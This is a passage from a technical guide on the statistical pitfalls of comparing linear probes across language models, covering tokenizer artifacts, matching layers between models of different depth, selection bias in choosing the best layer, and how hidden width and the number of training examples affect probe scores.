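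Building a separate word list for each model is easier, and *Instruction Capacity* recommends it for models with other tokenizers, since the paper averages over random sets of words. Separate lists are risky for probing, since a difference in the lists alone could give two models different scores. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found about 7,500 eligible words for GPT-2 models and 28,000 for Gemma 2 2B. The longer list presumably includes rarer words, and Li and Subramani found that probes do better on frequent words.

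It is safer to use the same items for every model and to choose them before running any probe. If one model's tokenizer splits an item's word, the researcher drops that item and the other half of its pair for all models, which keeps the classes balanced and the number of training examples equal. Words that stay whole in every tokenizer are mostly short and common, so the result may not hold for rarer ones. Reporting how many items remain lets readers judge this.

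A common set can also be used to check a finished study. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) repeated its comparison of models using only words that were a single token in every model's tokenizer, and found results consistent with the original ones.

### How a tokenizer artifact shows itself

A gap between two models is suspect if it shrinks or changes sign under another pooling rule. In *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023) trained systems on English to find words that describe events and tested them on Arabic. XLM-RoBERTa splits the relevant Arabic words into 2.0 pieces on average, and its F1 score, which balances missed events against false alarms, varied by 18.5 points across five pooling rules. GigaBERT splits them into 1.3 pieces on average, and its F1 varied by 3.9 points. Testing in a new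 language exaggerates the effect. On another dataset, training XLM-RoBERTa on Arabic instead of English reduced the variation from 16.0 points to 2.5.

The table shows how the gap between two models changes with the rule. A positive number means that the first model leads.

| Models and task | Gap under one rule | Gap under another | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa and mBERT, Finnish noun case | first piece: +16.6 points | last piece: +3.7 points | Ács and colleagues |
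| XLM-RoBERTa and GigaBERT, Arabic events | first piece: −3.0 points | last piece: +11.1 points | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 17 properties | last token: +0.026 AUROC | average: 0.000 | Agarwal |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, truthfulness | last token: 0.000 AUROC | highest token: +0.041 | Sadeghi and Becker |

The first two rows point most clearly to tokenization, because the rules differ only in how they treat split words. In the last two rows, the models may also differ in where they gather information about a whole text, which is unrelated to how words are split.

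The second sign that tokenization causes the gap between the probes is that the gap shrinks when the researcher keeps only words that both tokenizers leave whole. Those words are also more common and easier, so the gap may shrink because both probes are close to their maximum score. The researcher can check this by comparing the whole words with equally frequent words that one tokenizer splits. If the gap appears only for the split words, tokenization is the likely cause.

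Some tokenizer effects will remain after all these checks because they arise in training. Dang and colleagues found that ByT5's scores rose sharply after the embedding layer, while mT5's started higher and rose less, presumably because a model that reads bytes must first assemble them into words. A pooling rule cannot remove this difference between the models.

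## Matching layers between models of different depth

After choosing a token position, a researcher still has to choose a layer. This is easy for checkpoints of one model, because layer 4 is the same part of the network at every training step. But the two models in the running example have 6 and 36 layers, and no layer of the large model obviously corresponds to layer 4 of the small one.

Many comparisons match layers by relative depth, a layer's index divided by the model's number of layers. Layer 3 of a 6-layer model and layer 18 of a 36-layer model both have a relative depth of 0.5. A researcher can also probe the same layer index in both models, probe the final layer of each, search each model for its best layer, or probe every layer and summarize the scores.

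These rules can give very different results from the same activations. Suppose the two models have the following accuracies at six relative depths. The figures are invented, but the curves rise and fall like those Wu and Wei measured.

| Relative depth | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | layer 1: 54% | layer 2: 60% | layer 3: 67% | layer 4: 70% | layer 5: 68% | layer 6: 62% |
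| Large model | layer 6: 60% | layer 12: 72% | layer 18: 81% | layer 24: 85% | layer 30: 83% | layer 36: 80% |

The large model's lead then ranges from −2 to +18 points.

| Rule | Small | Large | Lead of the large model | The comparison is fair if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same index (layer 6) | 62% | 60% | −2 | one layer does the same amount of work in both models |
| Same relative depth (1/2) | 67% | 81% | +14 | the deeper model spreads the same work over more layers |
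| Final layer | 62% | 80% | +18 | the property survives to the end equally well in both |
| Best layer | 70% | 85% | +15 | luck helps the search equally in both |
| Average over the six depths | 63.5% | 76.8% | +13.3 | a property readable at many depths should count for more |

A profile also has an onset, the first depth at which the score passes some threshold. With a threshold of 65%, the onset is at layer 3 in the small model (relative depth 0.5) and at layer 12 or earlier in the large one (0.33 or less).

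### Same index and final layer

Matching by index is hard to defend here, because layer 6 is the last layer of the small model but only a sixth of the way through the large one. Early layers are also uninformative for many properties. When Wu and Wei probed every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes for whether a statement was true, the first-layer probes were near chance in all of them, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48.

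Matching models at the final layer can exaggerate the difference between them, even though every model uses that layer to predict the next token. In the same test, the best layer was always 64 to 80% of the way through the model, for example layer 16 of 24 in the smallest and layer 64 of 80 in the largest. Using the final layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the smallest model and 0.018 on the largest, which would have widened the gap between them by 0.066. Li and Kim's grammaticality scores also come from final layers, so part of their trend with size may be due to the choice of layer.

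"Final layer" is also ambiguous. Most current models normalize the residual stream once more before predicting the next token, and software can return the activations from before or after that step. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), the state at relative depth 1 and the state used for the main comparisons differ by a normalization step, so the two sets of values may not match.

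### Whether deeper models stretch out the same computation

Matching layers by relative depth is a good rule if a deeper model does roughly the same things in the same order, in smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, which have 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the small model's residual stream to the large model's, about 1,300 maps. They scored each map by dividing the length of its prediction error by the length of the target activation.

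If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of those layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model. If it spread the same computation over more layers, each layer should be easiest to predict from the small-model layer at the same relative depth. The two models needed to share a tokenizer. They also needed to be trained independently, because a model distilled from the other might copy how the other arranges computation across its layers.

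Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth in the small and large models predicted each other best, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They concluded that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one.

This is a good reason to match layers by relative depth rather than by index, but it rests on one pair of models, as they acknowledge (the maps took 80 GPU-days). The deeper model in that pair had 1.7 times as many layers as the shallower one, while the ratio in the running example is six. The error is also computed over the whole activation vector, so the directions with the largest values dominate it. Grammaticality could therefore become readable well before or after the matching depth without moving the diagonal.

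Two other 2025 studies also found that layers match roughly in order. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matched all layers of two models at once, using models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Early layers matched early ones and late layers matched late ones, and a single layer of the shallower model often matched several consecutive layers of the deeper one. The method forces the whole matching to be consistent, though, and a simpler method that compared layers pair by pair gave noisier results.

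*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared models by which texts had the most similar activations at a given layer. Layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B resembled layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B, and Llama's layer 10 resembled Gemma's layer 20. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the later pair is at relative depths of 0.94 and 0.95, but the earlier pair is at 0.31 and 0.48. These layers are all multiples of ten, so a closer match may lie in between.

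### How much relative depth predicts

The most direct test comes from image classifiers. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained networks of many widths and depths and compared their layers on five similarity measures. Relative depth predicted some of the similarity between layers but did not adequately explain it. Similarity varied even among layers at the same relative depth, and a predictor based on the models' weights could predict part of that variation. These were small networks trained on small images, so the result may not carry over to language models.

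For language models, the studies from 2026 disagree about where layers at the same relative depth are most alike:

- In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), agreement between five models was 0.90 to 0.93 at the embedding layer, where it mostly reflects shared words. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle and recovered to about 0.65 at the final layer.
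- In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compared 23 models after transforming their activations using derivatives, similarity rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at 60 to 87% of depth.
- In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, similarity generally declined with depth on a measure that compares distances between inputs.

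The studies used different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but none of them supports assuming that two layers are equivalent just because both are halfway through their models. The Jacobian study also found that larger models resembled each other more closely in late layers. At 87% of depth, similarity rose by 0.068 for each tenfold increase in size. Matching by relative depth may therefore be least reliable when one of the models is very small, as in the running example.

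The depth at which a property becomes readable can also shift with model size. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights for facts about a word's spelling. When the prompt asked for the word's most frequent letter, they recorded the depth at which a probe at the end of the prompt overtook a probe on the word itself in a neutral sentence. The median relative depth of this crossover was 0.77 in the eight smaller models and 0.59 in the eight larger ones. They treat this result as exploratory because three similar tests showed the same trend without reaching significance. If the pattern is real, a comparison at a relative depth of 0.65 would probe the larger models after the crossover and the smaller ones before it, which would exaggerate the difference.

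### Luck in the search for the best layer

Searching for the best layer avoids these problems, but it favors the model with more layers. Suppose that the two models in the running example are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70% at every layer. On 400 test sentences, each measured score has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every layer of both a 6-layer and a 36-layer model, and each measured score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Some layers will score above 70% by chance, and reporting only the best layer selects for those errors. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 6 is on average 1.27 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 36 is 2.12 above it. The best layer will therefore score about 72.9% on average in the small model and 74.9% in the large one,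 a two-point gap caused only by choosing among more layers.

| True accuracy at every layer | Standard error | Excess, best of 6 | Excess, best of 36 | Unearned lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 85% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

This is too small to explain a 15-point gap, but it could account for much of a 3-point gap. A larger test set reduces it, and with 10,000 test sentences every figure in the table would be a fifth as large.

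The first row matters when comparing checkpoints. Near the start of training, a 36-layer model that has learned nothing about grammaticality would score about 55% at its best layer by chance. Later, when a few layers are clearly better than the rest, the others are unlikely to score highest by chance, so the best layer's score is less inflated. A best-layer curve can therefore start too high and show too little growth.

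In practice the bias is smaller, because the scores of different layers are correlated. All the layers are tested on the same sentences, and each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so a sentence the probe misclassifies at layer 20 will probably be misclassified at layer 21 too. Luck that raises every layer's score together gives no layer an advantage in the search. If the errors of any two layers have correlation *r*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.75, the bias is halved, and the large model's spurious lead in the 70% row falls to about one point. The large model's layers are also more closely spaced, so its 36 layers amount to fewer than 36 independent tries.

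Acharya and colleagues probed each model at 12 evenly spaced layers, with up to 800 examples per task, and compared the best layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on other data. The best layer was 0.1 to 1.9 points more accurate, depending on the task. If the layers had been independent and 70% accurate, the expected gap would have been about 2.6 points. The measured gap did not increase with model depth, which makes sense because every model was probed at 12 layers.

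### Choosing the layer on separate data

The remedy is to choose the layer with one set of examples and score it with another. In the running example, the researcher can set aside 400 of the 1,600 training sentences, fit probes at every layer on the other 1,200 and pick the layer that does best on the 400. They then refit the probe at that layer on all 1,600 sentences and score it once on the test set. Both sentences of a pair should stay in the same set. The chosen layer may not be the true best, but if several layers are nearly tied, picking the wrong one lowers the score only slightly.

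With fewer examples, cross-validation avoids giving up so much training data. Acharya and colleagues divided their examples into three parts and chose the layer for each part using the scores on the other two. They point out that this still leaks test data, because some of the probes that produced those scores were trained on the part held out for testing. Preventing the leak requires choosing the layer with separate probes that are never trained on the test part.

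Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, chose layers in two stages for probes that predict where a language model makes errors its own confidence does not reveal. Carmichael first swept all layers with one random seed and shortlisted the top four in the first 80% of the network, plus the overall best if it was not already among them. Carmichael then trained probes with seven new seeds at each shortlisted layer and reported the layer with the highest average. This keeps lucky results from the first seed out of the final averages and gives every model a shortlist of about the same length.

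The second stage still has some selection bias, because the same seven seeds both pick the layer and supply the reported score. The seeds change only the probe's starting weights, so all seven runs share any luck that comes from the evaluation text. For a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, new seeds would change nothing, since the fitting problem has a single solution. The researcher in the running example therefore needs new evaluation sentences.

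Carmichael also checked 12 models on a separate test split. The scores differed from the reported ones by 4.3% on average, and nine of the 12 were lower. Selection bias would make the test scores lower, but nine or more of 12 would be lower by chance about 7% of the time. The largest drop was 14.1%, which Carmichael attributes to using only three seeds on the test split. The ranking of the models did not change, and the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

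Another option is to choose the best layer from the same number of candidates in every model. Wu and Wei chose among five fixed relative depths (0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1) for most of their models. In a very shallow model, some of these depths can fall on the same layer. In a 6-layer network, for example, 0.6 and 0.7 both round to layer 4, leaving four distinct candidates. For the running example, the six depths in the table at the start of this section work better because each falls exactly on a layer in both models. The large model's true peak may still lie between two of these depths, which would slightly favor the small model.

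### Reporting the whole profile

Comparing models at a single layer can hide differences that are obvious across all layers. Acharya and colleagues found two separate signals when a prompt asked for a word's last letter. Probe accuracy rose briefly at about 10% of depth, by a similar amount in models of every size, and rose again past the halfway point, much more in larger models. The effect of asking grew with model size in the second half of the network but not in the first quarter. The best layer can fall in the early bump for some small models and in the late rise for some large ones, so comparing peaks may mean comparing two different signals.

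The layer where the score peaks is less stable than the peak score. In the 12-layer GPT-2 124M, Carmichael's seven-seed procedure put the peak at layer 8 (score 0.288), while a 20-seed analysis used layer 11 as the peak (0.282). In two Llama models whose profiles were nearly flat, the reported peaks were at layers 0 and 1. A claim that a property moves to earlier or later layers as models grow needs profiles with a clear peak and an estimate of how much the peak's position varies when the test sentences are resampled.

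Onset, the first layer where probe accuracy crosses a threshold, has a similar weakness. A single layer can cross early because of noise, and a 36-layer model has more layers where this can happen. Requiring two consecutive layers above the threshold helps, but two layers are a third of a 6-layer model. A fixed threshold such as 65% will usually give the higher-scoring model an earlier onset, whereas a threshold halfway between chance and each model's own peak compares only the shapes of the curves.

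Averaging probe results over layers involves no search for the best layer, so it has no selection bias. Researchers should average over relative depth, interpolating between layers where necessary, so that each part of the network has the same weight in both models. A model that represents the property in only a narrow band of layers gets a low average, even if the probe does very well there. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so using the same penalty on probe weights at every layer can by itself change how the results vary with depth.

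Researchers should publish their layer-matching rule along with the scores for every layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha read a fixed middle layer when they compared Pythia sizes. They warn that nobody can check how the layers were selected for OLMo 2, because the released files do not include the code that produced the probe scores. Accuracy rose over training in OLMo 2 1B, but without the selection rule a reader cannot tell whether the curve follows one layer or the best layer at each checkpoint.

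## Hidden width, probe capacity and the number of examples

In the running example, the 1,600 training sentences give about three sentences per probe weight on the small model (512 weights) and about one sentence per three weights on the large one (5,120). A probe with more weights can fit more patterns, including ones unrelated to grammar, but it also needs more sentences to find the right direction. These effects push the score in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on the sentences.

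### Cover's count of separable labelings

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out exactly how much a linear classifier can fit. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions and label each one by a fair coin flip. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, gives the chance that some flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels:

*P*(*N*, *d*) = [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*−1)] / 2^(*N*−1),

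where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If *N* is no larger than *d*, the chance is 1. The formula comes from counting. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem, the number of separable labelings is twice the sum in the brackets, and there are 2^*N* labelings in all.

The same expression is the chance that *N* − 1 fair coin flips give at most *d* − 1 heads. At *N* = 2*d* there are 2*d* − 1 flips, so by symmetry this chance is exactly one half. When *d* is large, the chance falls abruptly as *N* passes 2*d*.

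For 1,600 sentences there are 1,599 flips, with an average of 799.5 heads and a standard deviation of 20. At width 512 the formula gives the chance of 511 heads or fewer, which is effectively zero because 511 is 14 standard deviations below the average. At width 768 the cutoff is 767 heads, 1.6 standard deviations below the average, and the chance is about 5%. At width 1,024 the chance is practically 100%. It rises from 1% to 99% between widths 754 and 847.

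| Hidden width | Pythia models | Sentences per dimension | Chance of separating random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 70M | 3.1 | about 0 |
| 768 | 160M | 2.1 | about 5% |
| 1,024 | 410M | 1.6 | about 1 |
| 2,048 | 1B, 1.4B | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5,120 | 12B | 0.3 | 1 |

Adding a constant *b* lets a probe shift its boundary away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension. This raises the figure at width 768 from about 5% to about 6% and changes nothing else in the table.

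The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning roughly that no *d* of them lie in a smaller subspace. If they do, fewer labelings are separable, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes. Activations can violate this assumption. At the embedding layer, for example, all sentences that end in the same token have the same final-token vector, and no probe can give identical points different labels.

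Cover's formula also addresses only whether a separating boundary exists. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) calls the ratio *N*/*d* = 2 the storage capacity of a linear readout and mentions later work on the harder case where every point must clear the boundary by some margin. Penalizing large weights has a similar effect to requiring a margin, so a penalized probe may leave training errors that an unpenalized one would remove.

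### Fitting the training labels and predicting new ones

The wide probe's ability to fit any set of training labels does not by itself explain its higher test score. Suppose the researcher replaces the grammaticality labels with coin flips. The probe on the large model fits all 1,600 training sentences perfectly and then gets about 50% of the 400 test sentences right, because their labels came from separate flips. The probe on the small model also gets about 50%. The extra capacity does make training accuracy uninformative, since it will be 100% on the large model whatever the labels are.

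Greater hidden width can inflate a probe's test score when the training and test sentences share something other than the probed property that predicts the label. Repeated words are the best-documented case. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type a random part-of-speech tag and trained a linear probe on ELMo, an older language model, to predict these tags. The probe got 71.2% right on new text because most of the words in that text had also occurred in training.

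Cover's formula implies that if every word had one fixed vector, a probe on a model of width *d* could memorize random yes-or-no labels for roughly 2*d* words. That is about 1,000 words at width 512 and 10,000 at width 5,120. Real vectors change with context, which makes memorizing harder. Still, a probe on the larger model might easily memorize the labels of 3,000 nouns when a probe on the smaller model could not.

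Shortcuts in the dataset have much the same effect. If every subject in the running example is plural, "likes" appears only in ungrammatical sentences, and a probe that detects this word will score well. A wider activation vector can hold more such facts in a form that a linear probe can read, and the probe can combine many weak cues. To control for this, the researcher can keep some verbs out of the training sentences and test on those verbs. If the large model's score then drops much further than the small model's, part of its lead came from cues tied to particular words.

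### How too few examples lower the score

Width costs accuracy when the probe has to estimate its direction from too little data. The mass-mean probe shows this most clearly. Suppose the two classes are round clouds with a spread of 1 in every direction, and write *s* for the true distance between their centers. Each class average comes from *N*/2 sentences, so the difference between the averages carries an error with variance 4/*N* in each coordinate. Those errors add up over *d* coordinates and tilt the probe's direction away from the true one. The separation the probe achieves on new sentences is approximately

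*s* / √(1 + 4*d*/(*N* *s*²)).

With equal classes, accuracy is the normal distribution function evaluated at half this separation. The table gives the results for 1,600 training sentences.

| True separation *s* | Accuracy with the true direction | At width 512 | At width 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| 3 | 93% | 92% | 83% |

Grammaticality is equally separable in both models in each row, but the wide model scores 8 to 12 points lower. For the running example, the formula predicts that the measured 70% and 85% would rise to about 75% and 94% with unlimited sentences, widening the gap from 15 points to 19. Round clouds are close to a worst case, and the loss is usually smaller for real activations because they concentrate in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

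The loss depends on *d* and *N* only through their ratio, which is the reason to count examples per dimension. To keep 95% of the true separation, a mass-mean probe needs about 37/*s*² examples per dimension, which is about 9 when *s* is 2 and more than 900 when *s* is 0.2. Even a perfect probe would be right only 54% of the time when *s* is 0.2.

The formula also applies to checkpoints of one model, even though they share a width. If the true separation doubles from 1 to 2 during training, the measured separation at width 5,120 grows about 3.6-fold. A plot of class separation against training step will therefore exaggerate the growth unless the probe has plenty of examples.

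Label noise can hurt a probe fit without a penalty most when its width is close to the number of labels. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes linear regression on learned representations and derives how much label noise ends up in the probe's error. With *d* dimensions and *N* labels, the noise variance is multiplied by min(*d*/*N*, 1) / |*d*/*N* − 1|, which diverges where *d* equals *N*. For 1,600 labels, the factor is 0.47 at width 512, 3.6 at width 2,048 and 0.45 at width 5,120. A researcher who ran unpenalized regression across the Pythia sizes could therefore see the score dip at the middle widths and recover, even if the middle models' representations were no worse. The noise factor is small at width 5,120, but a probe with more weights than labels also misses part of the signal. In their model, it recovers only about *N*/*d* of a signal lying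 outside the dominant direction, or 31% at this width. A penalty on large weights smooths out the peak. A logistic probe may peak at a slightly different width, because its peak depends on when the classes become separable.

### The sweep on Qwen 2.5 0.5B

Carmichael tested how many examples per dimension are enough on Qwen 2.5 0.5B (width 896), using seven budgets from 150 to 1,000 tokens per dimension. The probe again predicted errors that the model's confidence does not reveal. Its score was the rank correlation between its output and the model's error on each token, after controlling for confidence and activation size. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as the detection floor, because random and shuffled probes score near or below that, and calls scores of 0.21 and above healthy.

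| Examples per dimension | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| below 450 | 134,400 at the smallest budget | 0.145 to 0.153 |
| 600 | 537,600 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 716,800 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 896,000 | 0.248 |

At 150 examples per dimension, the probe scored about 0.15, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 across seven probe seeds. A researcher who stopped there would have reported a tight interval and concluded that the signal was barely present, but the score at 1,000 examples per dimension was about twenty of those standard deviations higher. The spread across seeds can't reveal a shortage of data, and neither can fresh samples of the same size, since each would give a score that is too low by a similar amount. Detecting the shortage requires more examples per dimension.

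Carmichael scaled budgets with width for all comparisons between models, with 350 tokens per dimension as the standard. In tokens, that rule and the 600 that the smallest Qwen model needed come to:

| Hidden width | 350 per dimension | 600 per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 179,200 | 307,200 |
| 896 | 313,600 | 537,600 |
| 2,048 | 716,800 | 1,228,800 |
| 5,120 | 1,792,000 | 3,072,000 |

These budgets are feasible only because Carmichael's labels take almost no work to produce. Each label is the model's own error on a token of ordinary text. In the running example, each labeled sentence supplies one activation, so 600 activations per dimension would require three million labeled sentences for the large model.

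The running example doesn't need that many. Carmichael's target was a weak signal, and the formula for the mass-mean probe shows how quickly the required number of examples rises as the separation shrinks. By contrast, Wu and Wei's truth probes on the same 0.5B model got halfway from chance error to their best possible error with 8,200 labels, or roughly nine per dimension.

The threshold of 450 to 600 tokens per dimension may also not be general. Carmichael swept only this one model in detail, and suggests that models narrower than about 1,000 need more data per dimension. But GPT-2 124M, with a width of 768, scored 0.288 at 350 tokens per dimension. Qwen 2.5 14B, with a width of 5,120, scored 0.194 at only 68 tokens per dimension and 0.214 at 350. The 0.194 score took about 350,000 tokens, fewer than the 0.5B model had at 450 per dimension, where it still scored at the floor. Neither the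 number of tokens per dimension nor the total number needed carries over from one model to the next.

Carmichael trained every probe for 20 passes through its data in batches of 4,096 tokens, so probes with bigger budgets got more optimization steps as well as more examples. Training took about 660 steps at the smallest budget and 2,600 at 600 examples per dimension. Some of the jump in the sweep could also come from small-budget probes that had not finished training. Running the small budgets for as many steps as the large ones would show whether it does.

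### Scaling the data, learning curves and equal widths

The simplest remedy is to give every model the same number of examples per dimension. In the running example, this means 16,000 sentences for the large model and 1,600 for the small one. Random labels are then practically inseparable in both models, and in the round-cloud calculation both probes lose the same share of a given separation.

Scaling the number of examples with width can also overcorrect. Wu and Wei's largest model needed far fewer labels than their smallest, so this scaling would have given more labels to the model that needed fewer. The extra 14,400 sentences also contain verbs and constructions that the small model's probe never saw, which gives the large model's probe a separate advantage.

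With a learning curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a ratio of examples to dimensions in advance. They fit each probe on 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 sentences, repeat this with several random subsets, and plot test accuracy against the number of sentences. If both models' curves have leveled off and the gap between them persists, a shortage of examples probably didn't cause it. If the large model's curve is still climbing at 1,600, its score is a lower bound, and the researcher should either collect more sentences or report that the gap depends on the number of sentences. Wu and Wei's formula can extrapolate to unlimited labels, though not very reliably from four points. A level curve can also be misleading, as in Carmichael's sweep, which was flat from 150 to about 450 examples per dimension and then rose by almost half.

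Comparing models of equal width removes width as a confound. Carmichael's score was 0.246 on Pythia-1B and 0.106 on the equally wide Pythia-1.4B, so width cannot explain that gap. Pythia-410M scored 0.105, almost the same as Pythia-1.4B, although it is half as wide. Few suites include equal-width pairs, and none has a pair that spans the tenfold difference in the running example.

### Projecting to a common dimension

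Another option is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of coordinates before fitting the probe. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Keeping the top 64 directions in both models gives each probe 64 weights and 25 sentences per weight.

Reducing activations with PCA sometimes changes probe results very little. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* kept 64 components of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the AUROC of mass-mean probes changed by less than one percentage point. But the comparison with the full space covers only mass-mean probes, which are probably the least sensitive to PCA. They weight each direction by the raw distance between the class averages, so directions with little variance contribute little to their scores. A logistic probe can put large weights on these directions,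 which PCA removes.

For some properties, reducing the activations with PCA removes the signal. In GPT-2 124M, the direction of Carmichael's probe was almost perpendicular to the first principal component (cosine 0.002), and the top ten components together captured 3.7% of it. Carmichael concludes that standard dimensionality reduction would miss the signal. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a property the model relies on can lie along a direction with little variance.

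Njaradi and colleagues studied how many components to keep, using Pythia-70M at ten checkpoints from step 2 to the end of training. They trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2, with 100 to 67,349 labeled sentences and 14 numbers of components from 2 to 512. With 2,000 labels, the best number of components fell as the model trained. With the largest label sets, accuracy kept rising with the number of components, so keeping nearly all of them worked best. With 100 labels, the best number was also high, but it was unstable from run to run.

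Their theory explains most of this. A model with little pretraining has poorly formed top components, so discarding the rest throws away signal. After long pretraining the top components are informative, and a probe with few labels does better by ignoring the others. A probe with many labels can learn which directions are useful. A fixed number of components is therefore closer to the best choice at some checkpoints than at others. Keeping very few penalizes the early checkpoints and keeping many penalizes the late ones, so the choice changes the slope of the curve over training.

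The best number of components also changes with the task and with errors in the labels. Njaradi and colleagues extended the experiment to nine language-understanding datasets and two model sizes, and replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random ones. The table gives the average best number of components, with PCA fitted on the labeled sentences.

| Task | 70M, clean labels | 70M, 80% random | 410M, clean labels | 410M, 80% random |
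|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 17 | 10 | 65 | 16 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 273 | 106 | 428 | 167 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 364 | 227 | 672 | 355 |
| Mean of nine tasks | 185 | 99 | 321 | 147 |

Njaradi and colleagues found no systematic dependence on model size, and the clean-label means are similar as a share of the width (36% and 31%). But a researcher who kept 185 components in both models would be near the average best for Pythia-70M and far below it for Pythia-410M. The grammaticality row is closest to the running example, and I would not be surprised if it understated the best number of components, since ties went to the smaller count and a probe that learned little would produce many ties.

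Their tuned probes matched or beat probes on the full activations, but this was nearly guaranteed, because the full width was one of the 14 options and they chose the best option on the same validation sentences they used for the score. Choosing the number of components creates the same selection problem as choosing the best layer. The solution is also the same, which is to choose on one set of sentences and score on another, separately for each model and checkpoint. Reporting results for two or three fixed numbers of components also helps. If the large model leads at 32, 128 and 512 components, the choice of number is not producing the lead.

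Multiplying each activation by a random matrix can reduce 5,120 coordinates to 512 without favoring high-variance directions. The results are averaged over several matrices. If each class forms a round cloud, the projection keeps only √(512/5,120), or 32%, of the class separation. A large model with a true separation of 2 would fall from 84% accuracy to about 62%, while a small model that already has 512 coordinates would lose nothing. Real activations lose less because they occupy fewer directions, but the projection still puts the wider model at a disadvantage. If the wider model still leads after projection, that is therefore good evidence that its lead is not just an effect of width. If the lead disappears, the result is hard to interpret because the projection itself may have removed it.

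### Low-rank, sparse and mass-mean probes

The researcher can also restrict the probe instead of shrinking the activations. Hewitt and Liang limited the rank of their linear probe, which had to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags. An unrestricted probe has 45 weights for every coordinate of the activation. A rank-10 probe first reduces the activation to 10 numbers with a learned projection, then computes all 45 scores from those. Limiting the rank to 10 lowered accuracy on the random tags from 71.2% to 64.0%, but on the real tags only from 97.2% to 97.0%. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also reduced memorization of tags, with little loss of accuracy on the real ones.

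Limiting the probe's rank has no effect in the running example, because a two-class probe already reduces the activation to a single number and so has rank 1 at any width.

A sparse probe does restrict the two-class case. It reads only *k* coordinates, which the researcher selects on the training sentences. With *k* = 16, the probes for both models have 16 weights, but the large model has ten times as many coordinates to select from. With random labels and 1,600 sentences, the strongest chance correlation between a label and a coordinate would be about 0.08 among 512 independent coordinates and 0.10 among 5,120. Selecting from more coordinates therefore picks up slightly more noise, which raises training accuracy and fills some of the 16 places with uninformative coordinates. The coordinates of the residual stream also have no meaning of their own, so a property could lie along one direction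 and still be spread over hundreds of coordinates. A low sparse-probe score shows that the property isn't concentrated in a few coordinates, but a linear probe that reads all of them may still detect it.

Mass-mean probes have the full *d* weights but do not search for a separating direction, so they are much less able to fit chance patterns in the training set. They still fit some, because every training sentence contributes to its own class average. On round clouds with random labels, a mass-mean probe would classify about 71% of its 1,600 training sentences correctly at width 512 and 96% at width 5,120, with 50% test accuracy at both widths. Greater width harms these probes mainly through the estimation error in the table of separations.

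Comparing logistic and mass-mean probes can help show where there are too few training examples. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, logistic probes clearly outperformed mass-mean probes on a dataset with 3,200 training examples (AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9, against about 0.8), but only slightly on one with 384. After the reduction to 64 components, the datasets had 50 and 6 examples per dimension. This pattern is consistent with a shortage of examples in the smaller dataset, though the datasets also differ in other ways. In the running example, if the logistic probe does better than the mass-mean probe on the small model but worse on the large one, the large model's logistic probe probably needs more than 1,600 sentences.

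## Activation size and its effect on the probe

How strongly a probe's penalty acts depends on the size of the activations, which can vary even when width and number of examples are held fixed. Activation size is usually measured by RMS, the square root of the mean squared activation value at a layer. RMS differs between layers and models, and it can change severalfold as a single model trains.

### Growth with depth

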